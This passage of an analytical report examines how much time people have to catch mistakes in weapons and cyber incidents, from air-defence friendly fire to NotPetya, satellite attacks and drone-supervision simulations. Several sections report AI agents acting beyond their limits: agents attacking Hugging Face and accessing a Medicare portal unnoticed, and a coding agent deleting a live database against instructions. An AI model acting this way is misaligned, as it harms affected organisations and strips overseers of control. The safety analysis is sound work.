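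US Central Command's investigators attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry cited the transponder as well as the Patriot's criteria, the crew's training and the route that planners had given the aircraft. If the transponder were the only cause, repairing transponders would be enough, without changing how Patriot crews decide.

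The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that cockpits warn of every type of IFF failure. Either measure could have exposed the fault much earlier, while the Tornado was still far from the battery, rather than leaving the missile crew a minute to discover it.

The other fatal case shows that a second crew does not guarantee an independent check. On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that military investigators traced the error to operators at two batteries, who mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile.

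Patriot crews had practised mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that some of their skills in maintaining situation awareness had "atrophied". A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The task force added that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

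The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly-fire incidents at 18 percent of Patriot engagements during the main combat phase. That matches a total of 11 targets, made up of two friendly aircraft and the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriots appear to have shot down. With so few engagements, one more or one fewer mistake would change the rate by about nine percentage points.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752

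On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its forces expected retaliation.

The airliner began its take-off run at 06:11 local time, and the unit launched its first missile shortly before 06:15, according to FlightGlobal. This left less than four minutes after take-off to correct a mistake about the aircraft. The unit used a Tor-M1, a mobile missile system with its own radar. Its crew had moved the system and failed to realign it with north, according to the defence publisher Janes's account of Iran's official report. They believed the aircraft was approaching from the southwest, when it was coming from the airport to the southeast.

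The unit tried to notify the coordination centre within 30 seconds of detecting the aircraft, but the centre did not receive the message. The centre had cleared the airliner for take-off four minutes earlier, so its staff could have recognised the mistake if they had been notified. Neither the unit nor the centre had both of McFarland's requirements for intervention, information and control. The unit could fire but did not know that its target was an airliner, and the centre, which knew about the airliner, did not know that the unit was preparing to fire.

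Iranian procedure required an order before firing. According to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020), the operator fired when no answer came, and later fired again. The procedure required operators to hold fire if the link failed, which was the safer default, but nothing in the published account suggests that the equipment enforced this. A person who believes that a cruise missile is seconds away has a strong reason to ignore such a rule.

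A few more seconds would have helped the operator little while the link was down. He would have needed enough time to try another channel, or a reason to check the direction of his radar. The second shot required a new decision, so he had another chance to stop during the pause after the first missile, though that missile had probably already hit the aircraft.

Canada, which had lost dozens of citizens, examined Iran's explanation. The Forensic Team's *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* found no evidence that jamming caused the communication failure. The Iranian military had suggested that the command system was overloaded, which could mean that the link lacked bandwidth or that staff could not process messages fast enough. More bandwidth would solve only the first problem.

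Canada's Forensic Team found Iran's account incomplete because it concentrated on the operator. The team thought his superiors should have noticed a misalignment as large as 105 degrees, since a unit of this kind would normally be connected to an air-defence network. If this unit was connected, commanders could have corrected the error before the airliner took off. But without the unit's communication records, outsiders cannot tell what its superiors saw or how long they had to correct the error.

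### The BrahMos missile that flew into Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, which crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. The missile travelled about 200 km from Sirsa in northern India, according to Kadidal and Gairola's *Technical fault causes Indian missile to crash in Pakistan*. The last 124 km or so were inside Pakistan.

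The launch crew almost certainly could not stop the missile once it had been launched. India has not described any attempt to stop it in flight, and Pakistan's government publicly asked whether it had a self-destruct mechanism and, if so, why that had failed. According to Negi (2024), in *What Caused Accidental Firing Of BrahMos Missile That Landed In Pakistan?*, India's air force later told a court that the launch happened because the missile's combat connectors had stayed attached to a junction box. Someone could have disconnected them at any time before firing. Inspectors were auditing the exercise during which the missile was launched, according to Businessworld's *Commanding officer, others to blame for accidentally firing BrahMos missile into Pakistan*, but the inspection did not prevent the launch.

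Pakistani officers had a few minutes to assess the missile. Pakistan's military said it tracked the missile from 18:43 until it came down at 18:50. At a typical BrahMos speed of 900 m/s, the part of the flight inside Pakistan would have taken about 2 minutes and 20 seconds. In that time, officers would have had to work out whether the missile was armed, where it was going, and whether more would follow. Radar could help them determine its course, but only India could have told them that the launch was an accident.

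India acknowledged the accident two days later, according to Kimball's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*. Pakistan did not fire back, so its leaders still had time to find out what had happened. An immediate telephone call would have given them much more useful information than a few extra seconds of radar warning. A year later, India's government told a court that the misfire could have led to a "warlike situation", as The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reported.

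The cause remains disputed. India first blamed a technical malfunction. In August 2022 its air force said a court of inquiry had found three officers at fault for departing from procedure, and the government dismissed them (Kadidal 2022). One of them challenged his dismissal, so the government had an interest in emphasising the crew's errors when it described the connectors to the court. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani research institute, rules out an accident and considers a deliberate attack most likely. An attack is hard to reconcile with the missile's lack of a warhead, though India could conceivably have fired an unarmed missile to test Pakistan's defences.

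### USS Gettysburg

Shortly before midnight UTC on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 fighters over the Red Sea. Militarnyi's *Fighter Jets Mistaken for Missiles* reports that the ship's crew had mistaken them for cruise missiles. One of the ship's missiles destroyed a fighter, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other narrowly missed and fell into the sea, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

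The ship had entered the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman a week earlier. That night the carrier's group had launched its first attack on the Houthis in Yemen, who responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. A real cruise missile attack was therefore plausible, as an attack by an Iranian fighter had been for the crew of the Vincennes.

The US Navy's code word for possible friendly fire is "Bittersweet". According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), commanders saw what was about to happen too late for that call to prevent the shootdown. The missile was an SM-2, the type the Vincennes had fired. It can cover 20 km in well under a minute, so a warning after launch leaves very little time to recognise the mistake and act on it.

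Other people in the group knew that the aircraft were friendly, so extra seconds before launch might have helped, but only if that knowledge had reached the people deciding whether to fire. The fighters belonged to the carrier that the cruiser was protecting, and one was descending towards it. The command investigation blamed a series of missteps that night and a longer pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. According to the U.S. Navy's summary, investigators also found that the ships and aircraft had too few chances to train together before the deployment.

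The Navy called the shootdown preventable despite the pressure of combat, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). In 1988, by contrast, its reviewers accepted that Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he had. The two judgements concern different things, because a captain may act reasonably in a bad situation that better training and equipment would have prevented.

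### AI agents on civilian networks

The closest public cyber cases involve civilian AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

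OpenAI also learned only in August that a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, had been accessed on 18 June. The delay was at least 44 days.

Faster stop commands would hardly have shortened either delay, because most of the time passed before the company knew there was anything to stop. The dates don't show how much harm earlier discovery would have prevented, because some effects may have been irreversible from the start.

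### How people lost the time

In most of these cases, people missed their best chance to intervene before the final decision.

| Case | Time available | How people lost it | What would have helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | About 7 minutes for the crew, under 4 for the captain | Misread identity and altitude | A check of the altitude readout |
| Tornado | About 1 minute | Trusted a false classification | A short delay, or an IFF check after take-off |
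| Flight 752 | Under 4 minutes after take-off | Misaligned radar and a lost message | A working link to the coordination centre |
| BrahMos, launcher | Probably none after launch | No known way to recall the missile | Disconnecting the missile beforehand |
| BrahMos, target | A few minutes | No explanation from India | An immediate call |
| Gettysburg | Too little for a friendly-fire call | Misread identity | Working identification equipment and joint training |
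| Hugging Face | 9 days from first attack to containment | Late detection | Earlier detection |
| Medicare portal | At least 44 days before the company knew | Late detection | Earlier detection |

Several disasters began with a fault that existed well before the engagement, such as the Tornado's broken transponder or the Tor-M1's misaligned radar. People spent most of the time the system allowed waiting for a cue, as the hypothetical missile crew did.

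Misreading is harder to treat as a simple delay. The formula for the margin assumes that a crew will reach the right diagnosis if it has enough time. The Vincennes' crew reached the wrong one early and then stopped looking for evidence against it. Extra seconds help such a crew only if they bring new evidence or if somebody has the job of questioning the first identification. An independent observer would help most if they did not depend on the same sensor and had not heard the crew's conclusion.

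A recall link would have been of limited help to some of these crews. The missiles from the Vincennes flew for about 19 seconds, and the crew still believed they had identified the target correctly when the missiles hit. A link is most useful when the flight is long or the mistake is obvious at once, and both were true of the accidental BrahMos launch. The crew must have known of the mistake immediately, and they would have had several minutes to destroy or divert the missile if it could receive an order.

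### Hindsight and missing cases

Investigators know which reports were false, but the crew had to work that out. Fogarty's team could study the altitude record for weeks. The crew of the Vincennes had to read the same figures amid gunfire, shouting, and books falling from desks as the ship turned sharply. It is therefore easy to overestimate how readily they could have noticed the error.

Memories can also change after the event. Several crew members recalled seeing the airliner at 7,800 feet before or as the missile hit, but the tapes showed that it passed through that altitude about 33 seconds after impact, as it fell. Official statements can be wrong at first too. Crowe initially announced that the aircraft had been diving outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that Fogarty's report contradicted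 him on both points. Without the tapes, the false version might have become the accepted timeline.

In most of these cases, the armed forces or governments responsible for the error also investigated it. The American reviewers found no culpable conduct aboard the Vincennes, Iran focused on one operator, and India dismissed three officers. These conclusions may be correct, but each spared more senior people. Separate investigations by other affected countries, as with the Tornado and flight 752, drew attention to wider failures.

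There are also far too few cases to estimate how often people intervene in time. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control centre in the week ending 13 July 1988, and warships in the region let nearly all of them pass without incident. Some warship crews may have corrected a false identification within seconds without any inquiry recording it. In the Gettysburg case, Conservative Free Press' *Navy's Shocking Mistake* reports that the cruiser's crew also tracked a third friendly aircraft as a threat that night but did not fire. The outlet is partisan and its account needs confirmation, but if it is right, the case includes an example of successful restraint by the same crew.

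Interventions can also cause danger. On 8 June 1988 the crew of USS Halyburton challenged a British airliner that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as they directed and almost collided with another civilian aircraft. A count of wrongly fired missiles would not include near-collisions like this one.

No comparable public inquiry exists for a mistaken attack by an armed uncrewed submarine or an anti-satellite weapon. Armed forces have used these weapons too rarely and too secretly for that absence to be evidence of safety. Calculated delays and flight times are still better evidence for these systems than any accident record, although they cannot show how a crew would behave if the target turned out to be wrong.

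## Records of how long effects last

The airliners and fighters in those inquiries were beyond repair, but people can often restore what they lose in an attack on a radio link or a computer. This delays the point of no return, and records of past attacks and repairs show by how much.

### Measuring recovery

Military writers often label an effect simply as reversible or irreversible. Two measurements are more informative: the recovery time, and the share of the system's function that still works in the meantime. Engineers who study earthquakes combine them:

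lost function = share missing × time it is missing, added up over the whole recovery

A network loses more service by running at half capacity for ten days, the equivalent of five full days, than by stopping completely for two days, although the complete stop looks worse at first.

Both measurements describe technical recovery, meaning the system works again. They leave out effects that repairs can't undo, such as the death of a patient whose hospital lost its records, the loss of customers' trust, or a retaliatory strike.

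### What happens when an attack on a satellite stops

CSIS sorts counterspace weapons, which attack satellites or the ground stations that serve them, into four categories.

| Category | Examples | After the attack stops |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic physical | Interceptor missile, exploding satellite, rockets fired at a ground station | The satellite is gone and debris may remain; owners can rebuild a ground station |
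| Non-kinetic physical | Laser, high-powered microwaves, nuclear explosion in space | Anything from full recovery to permanent loss |
| Electronic | Jamming, spoofing (imitating a satellite's signal) | The true signal returns at once |
| Cyber | Stealing or corrupting data, seizing control of a satellite | Owners can often restore data, but a hacker's command may have ruined the satellite |

The category of an attack alone is a poor guide to recovery time. A satellite with a robotic arm might move another satellite or push it out of orbit permanently. In 2008 hackers reportedly gained control of NASA's Terra satellite twice, once for two minutes and once for nine, but sent no commands. The satellite was unharmed, but hackers with the same access could have destroyed it. An attacker using microwaves may be unable to control how severe the damage is.

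CSIS calls jamming completely reversible, but jamming a satellite's command link could prevent its operators from steering it away from a collision. Spoofing can also cause permanent damage if a ship follows a false position onto rocks.

The most destructive space attack ever tested is classed as non-kinetic. In the 1962 Starfish Prime test, the United States exploded a nuclear weapon 400 km above the Pacific. Babin, Gensler and Hathaway (2025) report in *The Anti-Satellite Threat* that it destroyed nine of the 25 satellites then in orbit. They warn that a modern nuclear explosion could make low orbits unusable for an unknown period, with radiation lasting for weeks or even years.

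In current wars, states have used only non-destructive counterspace weapons, according to the Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*. CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* names Russia and Iran among the countries that jam and spoof signals on a large scale. States may be avoiding destructive weapons out of restraint, but jammers are also cheaper than interceptors and much easier to obtain.

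### Why altitude decides how long debris lasts

When an interceptor hits a satellite, the fragments keep orbiting at several kilometres per second. Three tests show how much their lifetime depends on altitude.

| Test | Altitude | Trackable pieces | Time in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2008 | About 250 km | About 175 | Most fell within a week |
| Russia, 2021 | About 480 km | Over 1,800 | About 300 left after 15 months, 67 after 27 months |
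| China, 2007 | 865 km | 3,536 | Decades |

The Russian figures come from two Secure World Foundation publications, *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) and an earlier fact sheet. The Chinese figures come from the foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024).

Air density causes the difference. Even at these altitudes, traces of atmosphere slow each fragment, which then sinks into denser air and loses height faster. In a standard model of the atmosphere, the air at 480 km is more than 100 times as dense as at 865 km. A collision also throws some fragments into higher orbits, and NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2022) reports that some Russian fragments climbed as high as 1,440 km. But until drag changes its path, each fragment returns to the altitude of the collision once per orbit, and the denser air there slows it again.

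Solar activity also affects how long debris stays in orbit, because it heats the upper atmosphere, which expands and increases drag on the debris. NASA predicted that over 90 percent of the Russian fragments would fall within five years. About 96 percent of the tracked pieces had fallen after 27 months, probably in part because solar activity peaked around 2024. A few were still in orbit in June 2026, according to Samson's *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet* (2026).

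The remaining debris from all four countries' tests is disappearing much more slowly. In February 2025, 2,920 of 6,851 catalogued pieces were still in orbit, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Counterspace is a Growth Industry* (2025). A year later, 2,773 of 6,904 were. Allowing for the 53 newly catalogued pieces, about 200 had fallen, or 7 percent. At that rate, the number in orbit would halve in about ten years, whereas the number of Russian fragments halved about every five and a half months in 2023. Most of the remaining pieces probably come from the Chinese test.

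These counts cover only pieces larger than about 10 cm. Babin and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese test also produced 150,000 pieces between 1 and 10 cm, any of which could damage or destroy a satellite. An analyst quoted in Popular Science's *This week’s destroyed Russian satellite created even more dangerous space debris* said the debris had spread into a ring around the Earth within ten days.

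The debris therefore endangers countries that had no part in the attack. On 10 November 2021, the International Space Station had to move to avoid a fragment from the Chinese test almost 15 years earlier. Russia carried out its own test five days later. Its foreign ministry said the new debris posed no threat, but NASA calculated that it roughly doubled the risk from debris to the station. A country can replace a lost satellite within months or years, but nobody has a practical way to collect thousands of fragments.

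### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. The malware encrypted computers and demanded a ransom, but its makers had no working way to decrypt them. It spread by itself, using stolen passwords and a flaw in Windows. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the malware took down the network of one large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. Restarting a machine removed Slammer, an earlier worm that also spread across the internet within minutes, but NotPetya left its victims with unusable data.

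NotPetya hit the Danish shipping company Maersk, which had installed M.E.Doc on a computer in Odesa. According to Greenberg, Maersk's staff needed more than two hours to disconnect its global network, too long to save most of it. NotPetya also wiped all but one of the roughly 150 servers that recorded who could use which system. These servers held copies of the same records and were designed to restore one another. The remaining server was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. Without the power cut, recovery would have taken much longer.

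Maersk's chairman said that the company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Greenberg found that some staff worked for almost two months to rebuild the software. The chairman also said that employees still handled about 80 percent of the usual volume by hand. If that held for all ten days, Maersk lost the equivalent of two days' business. Disruption was much worse than this average at some ports, where lorries queued for kilometres because nobody could tell what was in the containers.

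Maersk put its losses from the malware at up to $300 million, and the White House estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion. Rebuilding the computers did not recover this money or replace goods that had spoiled in the meantime. The attackers could do nothing to help after the malware was released.

### The Viasat attack

The American company Viasat provides internet access across much of Europe through its satellite KA-SAT. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers attacked the network from the ground. Viasat's own account, published that March, gives the sequence:

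- At about 03:02 UTC, modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with malicious traffic.
- From about 04:15, large numbers of modems in Ukraine and other countries dropped out, most of them within 45 minutes.
- Within days, Viasat had stabilised the network.
- By the end of March, it had shipped almost 30,000 replacement modems.

The hackers got in through a badly configured remote-access system and used legitimate management commands to overwrite part of the memory in tens of thousands of modems. The satellite was undamaged and the modems were repairable in principle, but Viasat found it faster to replace many of them. An hour of malicious commands thus caused weeks of work, whereas jamming for the same time would have interrupted service for about an hour.

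The loss of function varied between users. The German manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept generating electricity automatically. It took the company about eight weeks to reconnect 95 percent of them. If a disconnected turbine had developed a fault that would normally be reset remotely, a technician would have had to travel to it.

Ukraine found a substitute much sooner. Babin and colleagues report that a minister publicly asked Elon Musk for help on 26 February and that Musk activated the Starlink satellite service over Ukraine within hours. The first terminals arrived two days later. Some users therefore regained communications before Viasat had repaired anything.

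Sources disagree about the military effect. Babin and colleagues write that the attack catastrophically disrupted Ukrainian command in the first hours of the war. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first described a huge loss of communications but later said the armed forces had used the satellite link mainly as a backup. If his later account is correct, the attack did more lasting damage to civilian customers than to its probable target.

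### Cyberattacks designed to be undone

In *Towards Reversible Cyberattacks* (2010), Neil Rowe, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, proposes that states build cyberattacks they can reverse. He describes four methods. The attacker could encrypt the victim's data and keep the key until the fighting ends, scramble the system in a way that only the attacker can undo, intercept messages and store them for later delivery, or deceive the victim, for example by making working equipment appear broken.

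Rowe argues that reversible cyberattacks would be more proportionate and would reduce the reparations owed after a war. They would also give the attacker more time to intervene. A commander who learns that the encrypted computers belong to a hospital could release the decryption key long after it would have been too late to recall a missile.

On 14 May 2021 a criminal gang encrypted much of the computer network of Ireland's public health service. Six days later the gang handed over the decryption key for free. The service still needed about four months to restore nearly all its systems, because staff had to check that the key worked, remove the malware and make sure each system was safe to reconnect. Meanwhile, hospitals postponed appointments and treatments.

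A state that planned for reversal could probably do better than a criminal gang, for instance by testing its decryption program beforehand and providing instructions. But several weaknesses would remain:

- The attacker might lose the key or refuse to release it.
- Victims might wipe the machines to remove the malware, destroying the encrypted data as well.
- They would have little reason to trust a decryption program from the country that attacked them.
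- Some information loses its value with time, such as a storm warning delivered after the storm.

The key also can't be hidden inside the malware, since the victim might find it and undo the attack early. The attacker has to deliver it from outside, possibly to machines that defenders have disconnected. Depositing the key with a neutral country would help with delivery and reduce the risk of loss, but that country would then learn of the operation. Leaders may also order an attack more readily if they believe they can undo it.

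### Ships, cables and people

An attacker can sometimes stop a ship without destroying it, because a ship without propulsion usually stays afloat. US Coast Guard marksmen in helicopters stop smugglers' speedboats by shooting out their engines, which the owner could replace. This approach rarely works against aircraft, because an aircraft that loses all its engines has to come down within minutes. A submarine that loses power may be unable to surface.

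A single attack can cause both repairable damage and permanent loss of life. On 12 October 2000, suicide bombers blew a hole in the destroyer USS Cole in the port of Aden, killing 17 sailors. The ship returned to sea in April 2002, so its technical recovery time was 18 months.

Seabed cables are easier to repair, but a specialised ship has to reach the break, lift both ends and join them. Recorded repairs vary widely in how long they took and how much service remained.

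| Cable | Damage | Time to repair | Function meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Lion1, data, Finland to Germany | November 2024, cut | 10 days | Almost complete, through other cables |
| Tonga's international data cable | January 2022, volcanic eruption | 38 days | Limited satellite service |
| Matsu Islands to Taiwan, data | February 2023, two cables cut | About 7 weeks for the first | Slow microwave link |
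| Estlink 2, electricity, Finland to Estonia | December 2024, cut | 177 days | 35 percent of the capacity between the countries |

By the measure above, Finland and Estonia lost the equivalent of about 115 days of their full connection. C-Lion1's users lost very little, because data can easily take another route. A remote island with only one cable has no other route. In a war, an enemy could also attack the repair ship or cut several cables at once, so repairs would probably take longer than these peacetime ones.

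On land and in the air, people can also repair much of the equipment. In the Falklands War of 1982, a British bomb left a crater in the runway at Stanley, but Argentine transport aircraft kept landing there until the war ended.

### Letting machines act only where people can undo the effects

These differences matter for a proposed rule on when machines may act without approval. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that some cyber defences, such as quarantining a computer that is leaking data, have to happen faster than anyone can approve them. It proposes that an accountable person decide in advance what the machine may do. The machine would then act alone within those limits, and people would review its actions afterwards. The defining condition is that each action be reversible "on a timescale the organisation can tolerate".

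Ghanem illustrates the point with a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The deletion could have been a disaster, but it was only an inconvenience because the company recovered the data from a stored copy.

Reversibility is one of five properties in the full framework. The others are:

- the severity of the harm if the action is wrong
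- the time available compared with the time a competent person needs, which is close to the margin used for weapons
- whether something independent of the machine can check its judgement
- whether an enemy can manipulate the information it acts on

A jammer could meet the reversibility condition if it switched itself off every minute unless a person renewed the order. Software that isolates infected computers could also meet it if its owners had tested how to reconnect them. The torpedo, the missiles, the drone and the anti-satellite interceptor could not meet it. Malware like NotPetya could not meet it either, because its makers could neither limit its spread nor restore the data.

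Defence against missiles is the hardest case. A ship's Phalanx gun may have five seconds to fire, and a mistake could kill a pilot. A strict reading of Ghanem's defining condition would leave the ship undefended. Ghanem's detailed criteria are looser, because they can also let a machine take irreversible action quickly if there is an independent check. On a warship, a second sensor could provide that check, though an enemy may be able to deceive both sensors.

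Applying the rule to weapons extends it beyond Ghanem's framework, which covers software security. Ghanem writes that physical systems would need separate treatment because their effects are often irreversible. The framework is a conceptual argument with no new experiment, and it leaves each organisation to decide what is tolerable. The recovery records suggest using the longest plausible recovery time, since a hospital with the decryption key needed four months and Maersk's recovery depended on a power cut in Ghana.

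### When a reversible act provokes an irreversible response

The rule faces a serious objection even when recovery is fast. If a machine dazzled an early-warning satellite with a laser during a crisis, the sensor might recover as soon as the laser stopped. But the satellite's owner might take the outage for the start of a nuclear attack and launch missiles that nobody can recall.

This danger has a basis in nuclear policy. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider a nuclear response. The policy Russia published in 2020 included a similar condition for attacks that would disrupt its nuclear forces' ability to respond.

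Reversible means are also the more likely threat to these satellites. Most of them orbit at or near 36,000 km, beyond the reach of nearly all existing interceptors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*. China may want weapons that can reach them. The Secure World Foundation cites one analyst who concluded that a Chinese rocket test in 2013, which reached about 30,000 km, was most likely meant to help develop a weapon against American warning satellites over Asia.

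Dazzling other satellites could cause a similar misunderstanding. The Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2025) links Russia's mobile laser, Peresvet, to the protection of the country's road-mobile nuclear missiles. Russia may want to hide these missiles only so that they survive an attack, but an American commander who suddenly lost sight of them might suspect that Russia was preparing to fire.

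In the formula for recoverable effects, the deadline depends on how the victim reacts. Suppose leaders in a crisis would take an irreversible step after five minutes without a warning satellite, and operators need ten minutes after the laser stops to confirm that the sensor works. The last moment to act is then five minutes before the laser is switched on, so someone would have to prevent the attack rather than stop it quickly.

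Finding the cause of a sensor outage can take far longer than restoring the sensor. In late 1975, intense infrared light from the western Soviet Union temporarily blinded sensors on American warning satellites. Some officials suspected a laser, but the Pentagon concluded that the light came from burning gas pipelines. American leaders weren't facing an imminent war, so they could wait for an explanation.

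There is also evidence that such attacks do not automatically lead to nuclear war. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar near Armavir, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But a radar is easier to repair than a satellite, Russia had other means of warning, and Ukraine has no nuclear missiles whose launch the attack might have concealed. A US attack on the same radar would have been much more alarming.

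Ghanem's full framework can accommodate the objection because it treats the severity of a mistake separately from its reversibility. A state could put warning satellites on a list of targets that no machine may attack on its own, however briefly. Listing every satellite that an enemy considers essential to its nuclear forces would be harder, because states keep secret some of the ways their nuclear forces rely on satellites, and the same satellite may carry both ordinary and nuclear communications.

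## War games and simulations that vary the time available

In a simulation, researchers can repeat the same situation and change only the time available, which they cannot do with a real event such as the Vincennes engagement. Few published simulations do this cleanly. The simulations below range from one supervisor approving one mission to a nuclear crisis between two governments.

### Delaying one supervisor's approval

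The cleanest test is *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a small drone approaching a coast. Two defending drones and a ground vehicle may act only after a human supervisor authorises a response. The simulated vehicles ran real autopilot software, but a script played the supervisor, so the researchers could delay the authorisation by an exact number of seconds.

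If radar and a radio receiver both detect the intruder, the software records a possible target. If a camera also detects it, the target becomes a confirmed threat. The software sends the defenders out only while the target's confirmation and authorisation are both valid. A confirmation expires after 10 seconds and an authorisation after 15.

Borghoff and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of four delays. With 0, 5 or 10 seconds, the defenders set out in every run. With 20 seconds, they never did. The intruder needed about 8.5 seconds to cross the camera's field of view, and the camera kept renewing the confirmation during that time. The last confirmation then lasted another 10 seconds:

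time to authorise = time in the camera's view + expiry time = 8.5 + 10 = 18.5 seconds

Across all 80 runs, the threat stayed valid for between 17.4 and 19.3 seconds, so the limit on delay almost certainly falls in that range, although the researchers tested no delays between 10 and 20 seconds.

Whoever chooses the expiry time therefore also decides how long the supervisor can think. Borghoff and colleagues chose 10 seconds so that the software could combine reports arriving at slightly different moments without using stale ones. They conclude that the setting should also depend on how long a person is expected to need. Raising it to 30 seconds would give the supervisor 38.5 seconds, but an intruder flying at 6 metres per second could be 180 metres from where the camera last saw it by the time the report expired.

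The formula for nuclear crews shows how much a few seconds might matter. If a real supervisor needed a median of 12 seconds, with the same relative spread as the drivers in the take-over studies (σ = 0.48), about 18 percent of authorisations would come too late. Raising the expiry time from 10 seconds to 15 would cut this to 8 percent.

If the supervisor in this experiment takes too long to authorise a response, no response begins. A late recall order has the opposite effect, because the missile strike goes ahead. Not responding is safer if the intruder is a lost civilian drone, but not if it carries explosives. The experiment did not cover supervisors who want to withdraw the order after authorising the mission.

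Faster software would have given the supervisor almost no extra time, and a second camera would probably have helped more. Even when authorisation was immediate, an average of 12.2 seconds passed between the first detection and the start of the mission, nearly all of it spent waiting for the intruder to come within range of the other sensors. The software needed less than a millisecond to match the radar and radio reports. In 40 other runs, the intruder came from a direction the camera did not cover, and the software never confirmed a threat, so the supervisor had no time to authorise anything.

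Another of the experiments shows that a stop command can fail however early it is sent. Each simulated drone had a safety monitor that could veto dangerous commands. The drone hit a building in all ten runs when its own control software, which the researchers had tampered with, was responsible for carrying out the veto, but it stopped in all ten when a separate program blocked the dangerous commands. A human supervisor's order would presumably also fail if it had to pass through the faulty software.

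These results come from one scenario with simulated sensors. Twenty successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 84 percent. Above all, the simulation measures how much time the supervisor has, not how well a person would use it.

### A president with 15 minutes

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University in Washington, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's peace research institute (IFSH), created The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation in which the participant plays the US president and warning systems report incoming nuclear missiles. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, the president has 15 minutes to choose a response, and the retaliatory strikes on offer would kill between 5 and 45 million people. Those 15 minutes are much less than the 39 minutes of warning calculated earlier for a North Korean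 missile, partly because officers must first assess the alarm and some missiles are launched from closer.

According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, the researchers collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, in one experiment and two controlled observations. The simulation ends when a military aide shows the participant the codes for ordering a launch. In reality, this would be the president's last chance to stop the launch, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

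In a *Guardian* article reproduced in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Kütt said that the great majority of participants had chosen one of the three strike options presented to them and that "only very few decided not to respond". He was describing only the participants up to then, so the final share may differ.

The published descriptions mention only one deadline, and without a group that had more time, nobody can tell how many launches the deadline caused. Weiner told *The Guardian*, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway, and that some seemed to pick an option just to end the experience. If so, a few of them might have used extra minutes badly or not at all.

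People also approve of nuclear strikes when no missile is approaching. Scientific American describes a 2017 study in which Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked people whether they would use a nuclear weapon against Iran to save 20,000 American troops. About 56 percent approved if the strike would kill 100,000 Iranians, and about 48 percent if it would kill two million. Approving a strike in a survey is easier than ordering one, but given this result, time pressure probably does not explain all the launches in the simulation.

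The researchers conclude that their results cast doubt on the assumption that a president facing an incoming attack would weigh the options rationally. *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) contains transcripts of the participants' actions and follow-up interviews. Other researchers could use them to study what participants asked about, and perhaps whether those who launched had stopped looking for information early, as the Vincennes' crew did.

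### Autonomy as a signal

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published in 2020 by the American research organisation RAND, drew on a war game about a conventional conflict in which both people and machines made decisions. The players could choose how much autonomy to give their weapons, and they used these settings partly to show the other side their resolve and commitment. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to unintended escalation.

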